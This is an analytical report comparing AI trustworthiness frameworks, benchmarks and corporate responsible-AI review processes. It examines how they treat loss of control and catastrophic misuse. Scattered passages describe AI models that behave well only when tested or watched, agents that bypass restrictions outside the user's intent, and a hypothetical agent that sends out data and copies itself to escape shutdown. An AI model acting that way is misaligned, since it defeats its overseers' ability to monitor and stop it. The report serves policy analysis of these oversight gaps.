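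*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) looks at what happens when a company trains a model further for a specialist field. As one reason to study this, it mentions that general-purpose models gave false answers to between 58% and 88% of checkable questions about American case law.

### Turning the AI Act into tests

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, tried to make compliance with the EU AI Act measurable for language models. They started from the six principles explained in the Act's preamble, which closely follow the expert group's requirements. (The preamble also names accountability but does not define it.) For each principle, they translated the relevant articles into technical requirements and chose existing benchmarks to test them. For example, Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust, so one test checks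 whether a model still answers exam questions correctly when they are misspelled or reworded.

They put every result on a scale from 0 to 1 and took simple averages, reasoning that the Act does not rank one requirement above another. Overall scores for the 12 models they tested ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, with GPT-4 Turbo the highest. All of the models scored at least 0.96 on avoiding harmful content, but none scored above 0.63 on fairness. All scored zero on making their text traceable, because none had a built-in watermark.

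Even within the principle of non-discrimination, a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Guldimann and colleagues measured *bias*, such as stereotyped answers, separately from *fairness*, such as whether a person's sex changes the model's estimate of their income. Of the 12 models, Llama 2 70B had the best fairness score but the second-worst bias score, while Qwen1.5 72B had the worst fairness score but the third-best bias score.

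Several requirements have no usable score:

| Requirement | Score | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | None | The researchers considered it a matter for the whole system and its use, with no technical requirement for the model |
| Corrigibility | None | No clear technical definition or benchmark |
| Explainability | None | No adequate tools for explaining a language model's text |
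| Suitability of training data | None | No access to the data |
| User privacy | 1 for every model | The tests could not detect memorized personal data |

The near-perfect privacy scores come from a weak test. The researchers checked whether models had memorised personal details from one public dataset, mostly without knowing what the models had been trained on. INSAIT, one of the institutes behind the project, acknowledged at its launch that privacy and copyright remain difficult to benchmark. The privacy scores still count towards the overall average.

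The first two rows matter most for a comparison with AI safety, because oversight and corrigibility are the requirements most closely related to loss of control. Safety researchers usually call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. The passage of the Act that Guldimann and colleagues rely on is instead about whether people can correct or reverse an *outcome*. For example, a bank can reverse a wrong refusal even if its model is hard to change.

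LatticeFlow AI, which helped build COMPL-AI, later ran it on two small versions of DeepSeek's R1 model. Both ranked at the bottom for cybersecurity, according to eeNews Europe's *LatticeFlow AI finds EU AI Act compliance gaps in DeepSeek models*. Such comparisons help companies choose a model, but COMPL-AI is not an official test, and a good score does not establish that a system complies with the Act.

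### Averages, leaked questions and recognizable tests

An average can hide a low score on one property. In TrustGen, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Yi-lightning are a tenth of a point apart overall but 23 points apart on advanced AI risk. In COMPL-AI, Mistral 7B scores 0.72 overall despite scoring 0.40 on robustness and safety. Among the pruned versions of Gemma, one scores lower than another on ethics, privacy and robustness but still has the best average, only because of its unusual fairness score.

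*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI, and Multimodal Systems* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing eight separate scores, each from 0 to 4. Some failures would set a score regardless of the other results under the same heading. An AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions such as sending emails or running code, would get 0 for safety if at least 20% of its actions were unsafe. This is better than an average, but the threshold looks far too lenient, since an agent could take unsafe actions 19% of the time and escape the rule. The researchers have not yet validated the framework on systems in use.

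Test questions can also leak into training data, so that a model may repeat a memorised answer instead of working it out. Prandi and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that GPT-4's training included data from two mathematics benchmarks. Raza and colleagues would discard a benchmark's result if contamination reached 40%, and TrustGen reduces the problem by generating new questions. New questions also help keep a benchmark up to date. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) describes DecodingTrust and TrustLLM as "snapshots" of models at one moment.

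New questions do not help if the model can detect that it is being tested. Prandi and colleagues warn that preference training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests in obvious tests, while more sophisticated prompts still bring out the underlying tendency. The stereotype test is very obvious, because hardly any real user asks a chatbot whether it agrees that some group of people are drug dealers. A bank's customer would be more likely to encounter bias as slightly worse mortgage advice. To find this, a tester would have to give the model ordinary mortgage enquiries that differ only in the customer's name.

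### Dangerous capabilities and actions nobody asked for

Prandi and colleagues used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for the most capable models. They first compared the language model's judgements with experts' labels on 597 questions. More than 100,000 of the sorted questions related to models making things up. Only 31 related to offensive cyber capabilities, 17 to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and five to autonomy. None tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

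Some developers test for dangerous capabilities in ways these figures don't capture. According to the researchers' own survey, OpenAI and Anthropic both used SecureBio, a biology test that was not among the six benchmarks. Such specialized tests come mostly from AI safety work.

The multi-property benchmarks cover this only partly. TrustLLM tests whether a model goes along with requests for misuse, which reveals little about how much harm its help could do. TrustGen's column on advanced AI risk is closer to the concerns of safety researchers, but readers cannot tell from one percentage whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or merely declined to use it during the test.

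These benchmarks are starting to cover agents. LARA, published in May 2026 by the non-profit foundation Aithos, tests compliance with the AI Act and European data protection law. Nachez, writing for data protection officers in *With LARA, the regulatory risk of LLMs becomes an audit artifact*, reports that none of the 12 models passed and that some broke the rules in up to 93% of cases. Raza and colleagues come closer to testing for loss of control by scoring whether people can understand, interrupt and stop an agent. Guldimann and colleagues did not score oversight because they tested models in isolation. With an agent, a tester can assign a task, tell the agent to stop halfway and record whether it does.

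## How companies turn the list into a review process

Benchmark scores can inform the decision to release a product, but someone in the company still has to make it. Large technology companies organize this decision through their responsible AI programs.

### Four companies, four lists

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), publishes its current list in *Responsible AI*, and Google publishes its own in *Our AI Principles*. Microsoft and IBM have similar pages. The table compares the four lists with the six properties that most public frameworks share: fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency, explainability and accountability.

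| Company | Current list | What it adds to the six | Which of the six have no heading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Fairness; reliability and safety; privacy and security; inclusiveness; transparency; accountability | Safety, security, inclusiveness | Robustness and explainability, which reliability and transparency largely cover |
| IBM | Four pillars: transparency; fairness and human value alignment; robustness; privacy. Three "impact dimensions": human agency; societal well-being; environmental sustainability | Human values and agency, effects on society and the environment | Accountability; explainability, which is now part of transparency |
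| Google | Bold innovation; responsible development and deployment; collaborative progress | Innovation, collaboration | All six. Unfair bias and privacy are sub-points, but transparency, explainability and accountability do not appear by name |
| AWS | Fairness; explainability; privacy and security; safety; controllability; veracity and robustness; governance; transparency | Safety, security, controllability, veracity, governance | Accountability, though governance is close to it |

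IBM's list has moved towards the European one. In 2021 it covered privacy, fairness, explainability, robustness and transparency. IBM's head of AI ethics, Francesca Rossi, told Fortune (2021) that accountability, human agency and the effects of AI on work and society mattered too. IBM has since added human agency and societal well-being to the list, but not accountability.

A longer list doesn't necessarily mean a stricter program. AWS's *Responsible AI Lens* (2025), a guide for teams that build AI products, divides Amazon's list further, into ten dimensions. But AWS tells readers to treat every practice as a consideration, "not recommendations or requirements", and to decide which are relevant. Google has the shortest list and still reviews its products before launch.

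### What Microsoft requires of a product team

Microsoft applies its principles through an internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard. The Standard breaks each principle into goals and each goal into required steps, then matches tools to some of those steps (Microsoft, 2022). The second version, whose text Microsoft also released, has 17 goals (Microsoft, 2022). Microsoft rebuilt the Standard in the year to mid-2026, but the 2022 text shows in detail how the company turned principles into instructions.

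Suppose Microsoft had built the warehouse hiring tool from the NIST example. Under the 2022 rules, the team would have had to complete an impact assessment early, typically while defining the product. The assessment template asks the team to explain how the tool will solve the problem behind each intended use, then list everyone affected and the possible benefits and harms to each. According to the contents of Microsoft's guide, other parts cover fairness, the readiness of the technology, the role of humans and restricted uses. Named reviewers would have had to approve the assessment before development began. The team would then have had to update it at least once a year, before each new release stage, and whenever it added an intended use, such as scoring store managers.

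Some products also need a central review by Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives three triggers for this "Sensitive Use" review, which apply to foreseeable misuse as well as intended use:

- a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities
- significant physical or psychological injury
- a threat to human rights

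The hiring tool meets the first. A separate category, "Restricted Uses", has its own requirements. Microsoft cannot deploy another company's AI application for a restricted use.

The fairness goals in Microsoft's 2022 text are more specific than anything in the European list or the NIST framework. For systems that allocate jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar opportunities, the team had to write down the largest acceptable difference between the rates at which groups receive them, and then tested the system against that figure. Comparing these rates is a test for demographic parity, so Microsoft had chosen a definition of fairness, a choice the public frameworks leave open.

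It did not specify the limit, however. A tool that shortlisted 30% of men and 21% of women would have failed if the team had set a limit of five percentage points, but passed with a limit of ten. The goal also applied to lending, where equal approval rates can mean granting many loans that will fail, as the earlier calculation showed. The rules allowed for this by letting a team document "justifiable factors" behind a remaining difference.

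Two other goals dealt with human control and recovery from failure. The team had to name the people who would oversee the hiring tool, and to test on a nearly finished version whether those people could oversee it in realistic conditions. Recruiters would need to know when to override a score and how to avoid relying too much on scores. The team also had to record how long it would take to withdraw the whole system, or switch off one feature, everywhere it was running.

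### What happens when a product fails

The 2022 rules had different consequences for different failures.

| What goes wrong | What the team had to do |
| --- | --- |
| Evidence does not support an intended use, or later refutes it | Stop advertising that use and tell current customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system; then publish corrected documentation |
| Error rates are above the limit the team set | Try to fix the fault; if that fails, reconsider the intended uses and update the documentation |
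| Overseers cannot control the system well enough in tests | Agree a plan with the reviewers for managing the gap until the team can close it |
| The difference between groups is above the team's limit | Reconsider the data and design, document any justification, and tell customers about the remaining difference |
| A Sensitive Use with extra quality requirements misses its release criteria | Let the Office of Responsible AI decide how to proceed |

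Most of these steps allow a release with a known fault, as long as the team has a plan or tells its customers. The hiring tool could go on sale with a nine-point gap if the team had tried to reduce it and published what remained. Publishing the gap is more useful to a buyer than a general claim to follow the NIST framework, but the applicants, who are not the customers, bear the consequences.

Reviewers have the most power before development starts, since product teams cannot begin without their approval. A council of corporate vice presidents oversees both the reviewers and the product teams, and meets every quarter. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council.

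### The current rules and the number of reviews

Microsoft's rebuilt Standard separates models, platforms and applications. Each has core requirements, and further requirements apply in particular cases, such as AI agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. Another new chapter covers applications that Microsoft buys. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the revision, and the company analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

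From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, or about ten every working day. Staff answer a few factual questions about a product, and software then assigns the relevant requirements. At that volume, many of the reviews are presumably short.

In the same year, the Sensitive Uses team received more than 450 cases, almost a quarter of the more than 1,900 it has processed since 2019. More than 30% of the recent cases involved agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% involved custom systems for particular customers. About a fifth of those custom systems were for health care and life sciences.

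Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a different division of work. A forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves the release of models, while other experts and forums review the many applications built on them. In 2025, one of Google's teams also completed more than 350 red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a product to find unexpected failures.

IBM built its review process on an existing privacy program (IBM, 2024). Staff known as focal points start reviews in their own parts of the business. They check who will use a system, whether it could cause harm or violate rights, and whether it complies with the law. IBM also keeps a list of uses that need approval from its ethics board, now called the Responsible Technology Board.

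### Model cards and IBM's toolkits

A model card is a short document about a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. Researchers at Google, including Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, proposed the format in 2019 and recommended reporting results separately for different groups. A card for the hiring tool would list warehouse jobs as the intended use and give the shortlisting rates for men and women.

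The other companies have similar documents. Amazon has AI Service Cards, and Microsoft's 2022 rules required a "Transparency Note" for platform services offered to outside customers. Microsoft has published 20 cards for applications and platforms since January 2026. It also redesigned its model cards and training-data summaries, partly to meet a California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. A card's usual weakness is that the developer writes it and readers often cannot repeat the tests.

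IBM's toolkits are free, open-source software for measuring and improving a model. IBM Community (2025) describes three:

- AI Fairness 360 finds and reduces bias.
- AI Explainability 360 helps people understand how a model reaches its decisions.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox tests a model against malicious inputs.

On an older web page, IBM paired each toolkit with one of its principles, so a developer who looked up "fairness" could find a program that measures it.

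One method in AI Fairness 360, called reweighing, shows what such a program does. Suppose the hiring tool's training data covers 500 men and 500 women, and employers hired 150 of the men and 105 of the women. Each record gets the weight

w = (size of the group × number with that outcome) / (total records × number in the group with that outcome)

The weight is (500 × 255)/(1,000 × 105) = 1.21 for women who were hired and 0.85 for men who were hired. It is 0.94 for rejected women and 1.06 for rejected men. In the weighted data, both groups have a hiring rate of 25.5%, so the model no longer learns from the data that employers hire men more often.

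The developer still has to test the finished model, because other details, such as past night shifts, may be linked to sex and recreate the difference.

These toolkits work better for models that score or classify than for language models, whose output remains hard to explain. In 2026, Microsoft introduced ASSERT, a tool that turns a written description of how a system should behave into tests. Microsoft researchers also found serious flaws in common red-teaming measures and in using one AI system to grade another. These flaws can make conclusions about safety unreliable, and companies increasingly depend on automated grading to keep up with the number of products.

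### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The reviews described so far take place mostly inside the company, but a company can also ask an outside auditor to certify it under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The auditor checks the company's AI management system, which includes its policies, division of responsibilities, risk and impact assessment procedures, internal audits and reviews by senior managers. An annex lists controls, for example on data quality and information for users, and the company must justify any it leaves out. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a check each year.

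At the retailer, an auditor would look for a procedure for assessing bias, records showing that staff followed it, and evidence that a manager dealt with the results. The auditor does not certify the model and would not need to run the hiring tool on any applications. Like the NIST framework, the standard sets no maximum for the gap between men and women.

The certificate is still worth more than a self-assessment, because someone outside the company has checked that the procedures exist and that people use them. Its scope may cover only some of a company's services, so buyers need to read it. AWS supports the standard but warns teams not to treat its own *Lens* as a checklist for complying with the standard.

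### Evidence that the programs change products

The most detailed recent evidence comes from the companies. One case study in the Microsoft report concerns MAI-Image-1, a 2025 model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Testers noticed that it could depict children even when the prompt didn't mention them, as with "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the safety filter stricter, although this also blocked some harmless pictures.

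Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, went through a Sensitive Use review because it acts on a user's behalf. It needs the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless permission was included in the original instructions. It also refuses to evaluate the performance of individual employees. Microsoft offered it through an early-access program in March 2026 and released it generally in June.

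These are real changes to products, but Microsoft chose the examples, and ordinary product testing might have led to some of the same changes. The total number of products reviewed doesn't show whether the reviews changed them either. The number that reviewers refused, delayed or altered would be much better evidence.

Problems also get past the reviews. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the expected entry in the audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records, found no evidence that customers had been harmed, and fixed the fault.

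In 2025 its security response center received over 11,000 submissions about AI, of which more than 600 became full safety or security cases. Information disclosure accounted for 21.3% of cases and "AI-derived harm" for 13%. No published category specifically covers discrimination. This doesn't show that discrimination is rare, since a rejected job applicant would be unlikely to report it to a software company's security center.

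There is less independent evidence, and it is less favourable. Gadekallu and colleagues conclude from a literature survey that there is a "huge gap" between guidelines for responsible AI and their implementation, but they do not measure it. An earlier interview study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), helps explain how such a gap could arise. Employees responsible for AI ethics told the researchers that product launches took priority, that their own work was hard to express in the metrics their companies rewarded, that frequent reorganizations broke up useful working relationships, and that raising a concern could be a personal risk.

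In March 2023, during wider job cuts, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's principles. It kept the Office of Responsible AI and said it had added staff there and in product teams. The later growth in reviews is consistent with that claim. But a central office that sets rules does a different job from specialists who work alongside designers, so we cannot tell from staff numbers alone whether the program became weaker.

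A company can also change the list. In February 2025 Google removed its promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports. The old list also ruled out technologies whose purpose violates widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Under the new list, Google will use appropriate oversight and "due diligence" to align with those principles. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless".

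Google justified the change by pointing to global competition. In *Responsible AI*, the company argues that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to protect people and support national security. Under the old text, reviewers could reject a weapons project by citing one line, but now they have to judge whether its likely benefits substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks. The European expert group also retreated from "red lines", but its 52 members had to negotiate, whereas Google could rewrite its principles alone.

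The companies reply more generally that responsible AI programs have to change with the technology and that reviews help the business. The two heads of the IBM board compare governance to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster. Microsoft reports that it has updated its whistleblower policy to address concerns about AI, which may reduce the personal risk that the interviewed employees described.

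### A separate document for catastrophic risk

Several of these companies handle catastrophic risk under a separate policy. Google has a Frontier Safety Framework, and Microsoft first published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025. These policies apply based on what a model can do, whereas a Sensitive Use review depends on what a product is for. The hiring tool would never come under the frontier policies, but a model that could help someone build a biological weapon might, even before anyone had decided what product to make with it.

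The people involved are also partly different. Google sends its model releases to the DeepMind forum, and Microsoft brings in outside specialists in biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Microsoft has linked the two systems by adding requirements for frontier models to its rebuilt Standard, so that teams that follow the Standard should also meet the separate framework. Amazon's *Lens* is not meant for teams designing general-purpose models.

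## Whether the frameworks mention loss of control and catastrophic misuse

Google and Microsoft keep their rules on catastrophic risk in separate policies, and the public frameworks contain little about it either. In Europe and the United States, early drafts were more explicit about loss of control than the final texts. Coverage of catastrophic misuse has increased, at least in the United States, where official guidance has included it since 2024.

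Almost any clause about safety could count as a reference to severe risk, so a comparison needs a rule. A text *mentions* loss of control if it names it or describes AI systems escaping their designers' aims. It mentions catastrophic misuse if it refers to deliberate mass harm. A danger is *tied to an action* if the text also includes a specific step for developers or users to take against it. General clauses on oversight, shutdown and ordinary misuse don't count, because whether they are enough to address these dangers is a separate question.

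### The "highly controversial" passage in the European draft

In its December 2018 draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI ended its list of critical concerns with a subsection on "potential longer-term concerns". In a separate warning, the group called this subsection "highly controversial" and asked the public for views.

They started from the premise that all AI in 2018 was specialized and needed skilled engineers to specify its targets precisely. They then gave three examples of developments that seemed very distant but could do great harm, and explained each in a footnote:

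- *Artificial consciousness* could create large amounts of suffering, and conscious systems might need rights.
- *Artificial moral agents*, which reach their own moral judgements and act on them, could undermine human responsibility and self-determination.
- *Self-improving general AI* might lose its alignment with human values.

The last footnote describes one route to loss of control, in which a general AI builds a successor, possibly more powerful than itself, and the successor builds another, with nobody supervising. Even if the designers gave the first system human values, nothing guarantees that those values survive each redesign. This case is awkward for the rest of the guidelines, which depend on developers doing their work well, because the system can go wrong even when they do.

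The group wrote that research in this field should meet "safety conditions" and follow an ethics of risk, without saying what the conditions were. It also recommended spending resources on reducing uncertainty about long-term risks. It did not make the concern one of its ten requirements.

The final guidelines of April 2019 still have a short paragraph on longer-term concerns, with two footnotes. One lists general AI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence and "transformative AI" as concerns that some people hold but many others find unrealistic. The other defines a "black swan" as a very rare event with a very large impact. The group removed the explanation of how self-improvement could break alignment, along with the advice to researchers. It replaced the call for investment with a call for regular assessments of these topics, but did not say who should carry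 them out.

The final version therefore gives five examples of feared systems, up from three, but no longer explains what might go wrong with them. The premise is also less convincing now that general-purpose language models exist.

The draft comes closest to discussing misuse in its passage on lethal autonomous weapons. The group warned of an uncontrollable arms race and of military settings in which people give up almost all control, though it noted that such weapons could reduce harm to bystanders. It supported the European Parliament's call for a common, legally binding position. The passage concerns weapons that armies choose to build, whereas catastrophic misuse usually means that someone uses a generally available system to cause mass harm.

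The 2019 assessment list includes a more practical question about misuse, which is whether developers have considered how far their system could be *dual-use*, meaning useful for both peaceful and harmful purposes, and have taken preventive measures, such as not publishing the research or not deploying the system. A laboratory with a tool for designing viruses would have to consider this carefully, but the question applies equally to minor abuses and gives no priority to the worst ones.

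### How NIST's wording changed between 2021 and 2023

NIST also began with more explicit language. Its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, published in December 2021, refers in its overview to "catastrophic risks to society". In dealing with these risks, it recommends considering the total risk from unlikely but very harmful effects and "the need to ensure the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems".

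Total risk can be high even when each company's risk is low. Suppose 50 companies each run a system with a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Each company could reasonably call its own risk low. But if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5% in a year (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) and about 39% over ten years.

Thirteen months later, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) no longer discussed the alignment of AI systems. It uses "align" mostly for organizations, whose decisions about AI should match their aims and values. In 2021, NIST had said that effects that are long-term, unlikely, systemic and severe were especially hard to evaluate. The corresponding sentence in 2023 says that AI risks can be long- or short-term, likely or unlikely, systemic or localized, and high or low impact, which is true of any set of risks.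 NIST also lets each organization decide how much risk it will tolerate, so none of the 50 companies would have to consider the total risk across all of them.

NIST kept the reference to catastrophic risk. Section 1.2.3, on setting priorities, states that if a system's risk is unacceptable, development and deployment should stop safely until the risks can be managed. Its three examples are when significant negative impacts are imminent, when severe harms are already occurring, and when "catastrophic risks are present". The first two apply only once harm is close or has begun, so only the third could justify stopping while everything still appears to be going well.

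This NIST guidance is stronger on severe risk than anything in the European guidelines because it covers development as well as release. It is hard to apply, however, because NIST does not define "catastrophic" and the organization that wants to release the system also judges whether the risk is acceptable. In the surrounding passage, NIST tells organizations to rank risks within a given context of use. That works for a hiring tool, but a language model that can help design a pathogen has this ability in every product built on it.

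The instruction is also missing from the Core, the part that organizations work through. The closest outcome there is a decision on whether the system achieves its intended purposes and whether work on it should proceed, but a dangerous system might achieve its purposes very well.

### Weapons in, loss of control out

NIST addressed particular catastrophic dangers a year and a half later in its profile for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). The profile lists 12 risks in alphabetical order, starting with easier access to information or design capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The entry on information security includes automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws. It ranges from ordinary phishing to offensive cyber operations, without separating large attacks from small ones.

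In its entry on weapons, NIST reports that language models in recent research gave people planning a biological attack minimal help beyond what an ordinary search engine offers. Anyone making such a weapon would still need expertise, materials and equipment. NIST was more concerned about specialized design tools trained on scientific data, which might help design new harmful agents. It recommends monitoring whether AI tools can help someone plan an attack with such weapons, and which relevant data and tools AI systems can access.

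Loss of control is not among the 12 risks. NIST says it focused on risks with existing evidence and did not consider "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems, though it may add risks later.

A rule like this is sensible for a practical guide, but NIST applied it unevenly. The weapons entry opens "In the future", and NIST concedes that existing tools lacked some of the capabilities the entry describes. Catastrophic misuse was also speculative on the evidence available then. NIST included it anyway, presumably because the harm would be so great, and the same reasoning would have justified an entry on loss of control.

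Two of the profile's footnotes draw on texts that include loss of control. One quotes the definition of "dual-use foundation model" from President Biden's 2023 executive order, but stops after the model's size and range of uses. The order goes on to describe the serious dangers such a model could pose, and one of its three examples is evading human control through deception. The other footnote borrows a way of grouping risks from the 2024 interim edition of the international safety report, which put loss of control among the risks from malfunction. NIST's version of that group leaves it out and lists false statements, dangerous recommendations, privacy, bias and problems with suppliers. The rule about evidence probably explains both omissions, but a reader of the profile would not know that anything had been left out.

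The case for leaving out loss of control is weaker now. On 20 October 2026, the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, joined NIST's own center and other agencies in defining "SI control incidents", in which AI agents take significant real-world actions outside the user's intent, such as bypassing restrictions or breaking into other systems. Such an incident need not be loss of control in the strict sense, because the operators may regain control within minutes, but the agencies now treat this milder form as a practical problem.

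### Separate guidance on misuse

NIST developed its most detailed work on catastrophic misuse outside the trustworthiness framework. Its U.S. AI Safety Institute released a first draft of its guidance in July 2024, the same month as the generative AI profile. The second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), followed the next January. According to NIST, it sets out voluntary practices for identifying, measuring and reducing risks to public safety and national security throughout a model's life. The institute had revised the guidance after comments from more than 70 experts and added an appendix on ways to evaluate models. No final version appears to have followed.

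NIST's draft guidance on misuse covers a kind of model, defined by what it could enable, whereas its 2023 framework starts from a use. NIST therefore separates products from dangerous capabilities, as Microsoft and Google do. This separation makes the 2023 framework shorter and easier to use, and a retailer buying a hiring tool can ignore the draft. But a developer can also follow the better-known 2023 framework completely without opening the guidance on misuse.

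### The OECD principles after 2024

The OECD's May 2024 revision added the clauses on misuse and on overriding systems that show "undesired behaviour". These brought the text closer to addressing catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but it names neither. Its safeguards against misuse include human oversight and also cover unintentional misuse.

These clauses are useful for an agent that deletes the wrong files or a chatbot that writes fraudulent letters. "Undesired behaviour" could include resisting correction, but the OECD qualifies the duty with "as appropriate" and does not discuss what happens if an override fails. It also does not distinguish a forged letter from a biological attack. The wording is probably general because so many governments had to agree on it.

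The table applies the rule to each text. The last column gives the general provision that comes closest.

| Text | Loss of control | Catastrophic misuse | Closest general provision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European draft, 2018 | Mentioned: self-improving AI may lose alignment | Absent | Concern about autonomous weapons |
| European guidelines, 2019 | Mentioned: a footnote names general AI and superintelligence | Absent | Question on dual use; human oversight |
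| NIST concept paper, 2021 | Mentioned: alignment of powerful systems | Absent | Reference to catastrophic risks, whatever their cause |
| NIST framework, 2023 | Absent | Absent | Stop work if catastrophic risks are present |
| NIST generative AI profile, 2024 | Absent: "speculative risks" left out | Tied to an action: monitor whether AI can help plan attacks | Entry on over-reliance |
| OECD principles, revised 2024 | Absent | Absent | Override and decommissioning; safeguards against misuse |
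| NIST draft on misuse, 2025 | Not its subject | Tied to an action: identify, measure and reduce the risk | None needed |

No text in the table ties loss of control to a specific action. The entry for the 2023 framework is the most debatable, because the framework's instruction to stop work covers any catastrophic risk. That gives readers a reason to stop if they already believe a system could escape control, but nothing in the framework suggests this possibility.

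### Berkeley's additions to the NIST framework

While NIST was still drafting its framework, four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed practical ways for it to cover catastrophic risk. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) addressed events with "very high or catastrophic consequences at societal scale". They recommended that organizations look for possible misuse and unintended uses, include catastrophic risks in their impact assessments, and report what they find. They also proposed a supplementary profile for general-purpose AI.

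Barrett and colleagues last revised their guidance in February 2023, a month after NIST released its framework. NIST had not put catastrophic risk into the Core, where it would have had the most practical effect. The framework's sentence about stopping work is the kind of thing they had asked for, but their guidance may not be the reason NIST included it. NIST's concept paper had mentioned catastrophic risks six months before the first version of the guidance.

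The Berkeley group then wrote the supplementary profile itself. The first full version came out in November 2023, eight months before NIST's own profile for generative AI, and an update followed in January 2025. The profile keeps NIST's four functions and numbered outcomes but adds instructions for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

| What NIST asks for | What the Berkeley profile adds |
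| --- | --- |
| Determine and document how much risk the organization will tolerate | Set limits that rule out unacceptable risks |
| Record the likelihood and size of each identified impact | Check whether the model could have catastrophic effects, through misuse, dangerous unexpected behaviour or the same error in many places at once |
| Consider ways to track risks that are hard to measure | Track serious risks, such as badly specified objectives, even if nobody can measure them yet |
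| Decide whether development or deployment should proceed | Repeat the most important checks before each major stage or investment, including during development |

The profile is good evidence that NIST's structure can accommodate severe risks. The Berkeley researchers told developers what to look for without needing to add to the framework's seven characteristics or four functions, which suggests that NIST could cover these risks without rewriting the framework.

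But developers using the profile still decide which risks are unacceptable, which is the framework's main weakness. The profile also comes from a university, so a company can claim to follow NIST without having read the profile.

### Do the properties already cover these dangers?

A defender of the frameworks can reply that counting mentions is unfair, since a general standard for cars does not need to list every kind of crash. On this view, a system that really had all the listed properties would not escape control or help anyone build a weapon.

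Much in NIST's 2023 text supports this. NIST provides for shutdown under "safe" and for unanticipated uses under robustness, and it extends resilience to "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse)". In the Core, it asks for evidence that a system can fail safely when operating beyond the limits of its knowledge, and for someone to be responsible for deactivating a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. NIST also asks organizations to check regularly whether their existing controls work. In the generative AI profile, it lists the weapons risk under "safe" and "explainable and interpretable", so it evidently believes the existing characteristics can cover that risk.

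The definition of "safe" is a weak point in this defence because it applies only "under defined conditions". A lift manufacturer can define those conditions as a maximum load and a number of trips per day. But a determined attacker chooses the conditions for a general-purpose language model, and may spend weeks looking for a request the developer never tested.

The definition lets the developer decide whether safety covers catastrophic misuse. A developer could define the conditions as "a skilled attacker with a month of unlimited access", and the model would then count as safe only if it withstood that attacker. A developer who set the conditions as "customers using the product as described" would also comply with the definition.

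Several of the other characteristics make no difference to misuse or even make it worse. NIST's section on security is mostly about protecting the system and its data from attackers, but in catastrophic misuse the system can be working properly while people outside it are in danger. A model that gives accurate, reliable and clearly explained answers helps a weapon builder more than one that makes things up. Only safety and the reference to misuse under resilience count against helping such a person, and each organization has to decide for itself how much weight to give them.

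The provisions on oversight are written for systems that do not resist, which is a problem when the risk is loss of control. For example, a company might see an AI agent on its servers sending data to an unknown address. The company has a shutdown procedure and a named person responsible for it, as NIST asks, and that person shuts the agent down within a minute. But the agent has already started a copy of itself on a rented server elsewhere, and the copy is still running. NIST's instructions on incidents and recovery would then apply, but they assume that the company can still do something about the agent.

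People can shut down a system that deviates from its intended behaviour only if they notice the deviation. NIST devotes an appendix to the limits of human oversight, including cognitive bias and the difficulty of presenting a system's output clearly. The appendix covers ways people misunderstand a system, but not systems that behave well only while they are being watched.

The European list has the same gap. Its oversight questions include whether there is a "stop button" or a procedure to abort an operation safely. A developer can answer yes even if the button has been tested only on a system that does not resist being stopped.

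The defence works better for *passive* loss of control, in which people hand over decisions voluntarily. The European draft defines human autonomy to include "freedom from subordination to, or coercion by, AI systems". NIST's generative AI profile has an entry on over-reliance and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. It also mentions "algorithmic monocultures", in which many employers or lenders use the same model and therefore make the same mistakes. These passages identify the mechanism of passive loss of control, but they mostly deal with one user or one sector at a time, so a government could not use them to judge whether too much of the economy had come to depend on AI.

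Some outcomes in NIST's Core are specific. One covers the environmental impact of training models, and another mentions infringement of intellectual property. Both could have fallen under broader headings, but NIST evidently thought that organizations would overlook them without a reminder. Loss of control is easier to overlook than the electricity used in training, so the same reasoning supports mentioning it separately.

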